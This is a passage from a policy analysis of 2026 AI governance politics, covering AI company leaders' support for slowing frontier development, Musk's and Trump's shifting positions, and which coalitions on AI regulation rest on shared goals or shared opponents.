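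Altman and Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis also backed it. *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (Gulf News) reports that Altman promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI. The idea already had support inside and outside the companies. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had asked the companies to agree on a way of pacing themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

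Critics of the industry were more sceptical. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Amodei wrote that companies could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that affects everyone equally does favour whoever is ahead, but this can't explain why competitors who were behind supported it. Amodei also wanted outsiders to check his own company first. Karpf's main objection, that the companies shouldn't police themselves, applies less to the parts of the plan that depend on government.

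In November, Amodei (2026) turned more of the plan into proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In MIRI's view, a three-month delay between generations would be far too short.

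The companies also disagree about openness and China. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft and other firms published a letter defending models whose weights anyone can download. Eventually 235 companies signed it, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. A speed limit on a few companies is much harder to enforce if anyone can download and modify a strong model, so OpenAI may find it difficult to support both the limit and open weights.

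### Musk's changes of side

Musk has been part of nearly every camp. In 2015 he helped fund FLI's first research grants and co-founded OpenAI, partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. In March 2023 he signed FLI's call for a six-month pause, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. In 2024 he supported SB 1047 and also spent heavily to elect Trump. Democracy Now! reported that in May 2026 he, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks warned Trump against a planned executive order on AI, and that Trump cancelled the signing. Four months later Musk said "Dario is right" in response to Amodei.

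Musk may support these proposals because he wants to slow his rivals. In early 2023 xAI had no model for a pause to delay, and in September 2026 a general slowdown would have held back Anthropic, which was ahead. His support for SB 1047 fits this explanation less well, because xAI would have had to comply too. Alternatively, he may fear AI and trust himself with it more than he trusts anyone else, which would explain why he both warns about AI and runs a company that builds it. Either way, safety groups can use his support for a particular proposal but can't count on it for the next one.

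### Trump from September to November

Trump's officials were restricting powerful models before he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September. Nolan reports that over the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In August the government began voluntary security reviews. Later in September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence also encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

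On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) say he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, has "globalist" instead of "robust".

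If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strict American laws as well as treaties. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting only international control and could still accept Amodei's proposals for Congress. "Globalist" fits the occasion better, since he was speaking to foreign leaders and President Xi had called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In both versions he also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so safety advocates have little reason for confidence.

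His statements also varied with his audience. He dismissed the danger when he spoke to a summit of technology investors, although the populists in his party want guardrails. He acted more consistently, keeping the White House in charge of restricting AI and resisting rules that would bind the White House itself.

### Shared goals or a shared opponent

In these alliances, partners who share a goal would accept a concession from the companies if it served that goal, but partners who share only an opponent would start to argue about whether the concession was enough.

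| Alliance | Mainly rests on | What could split it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the 2025 ban on state laws | A shared opponent | A federal law that protects children but does little else |
| Signatories of the superintelligence statement | A shared goal | Deciding when the technology is safe enough |
| Signatories of the pro-human declaration | A shared opponent, with some shared goals | Choosing which principles go into a bill |
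| Opponents of data centres | A shared opponent | Cheaper electricity, or a different site |
| Company leaders who want slower progress | A shared goal | Suspected cheating, open models or China |
| Trump's technology investors and populists | Shared opponents | Binding rules for AI companies |

A shared opponent has been enough for these alliances to block proposals. The ban on state laws failed in the Senate, and voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. Passing a law is harder because the partners must agree on its contents. The company leaders share a more definite goal, but they are competitors and need a government to enforce any agreement.

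Amodei's proposals could bring these alliances together. The Trump supporters who signed the Humans First letter want the government to approve powerful models before release, and he wants it to be able to block risky training. Passing a law would require them to vote for his plan, although many of them regard the company he heads as "woke" and some think that what he is building is blasphemous.
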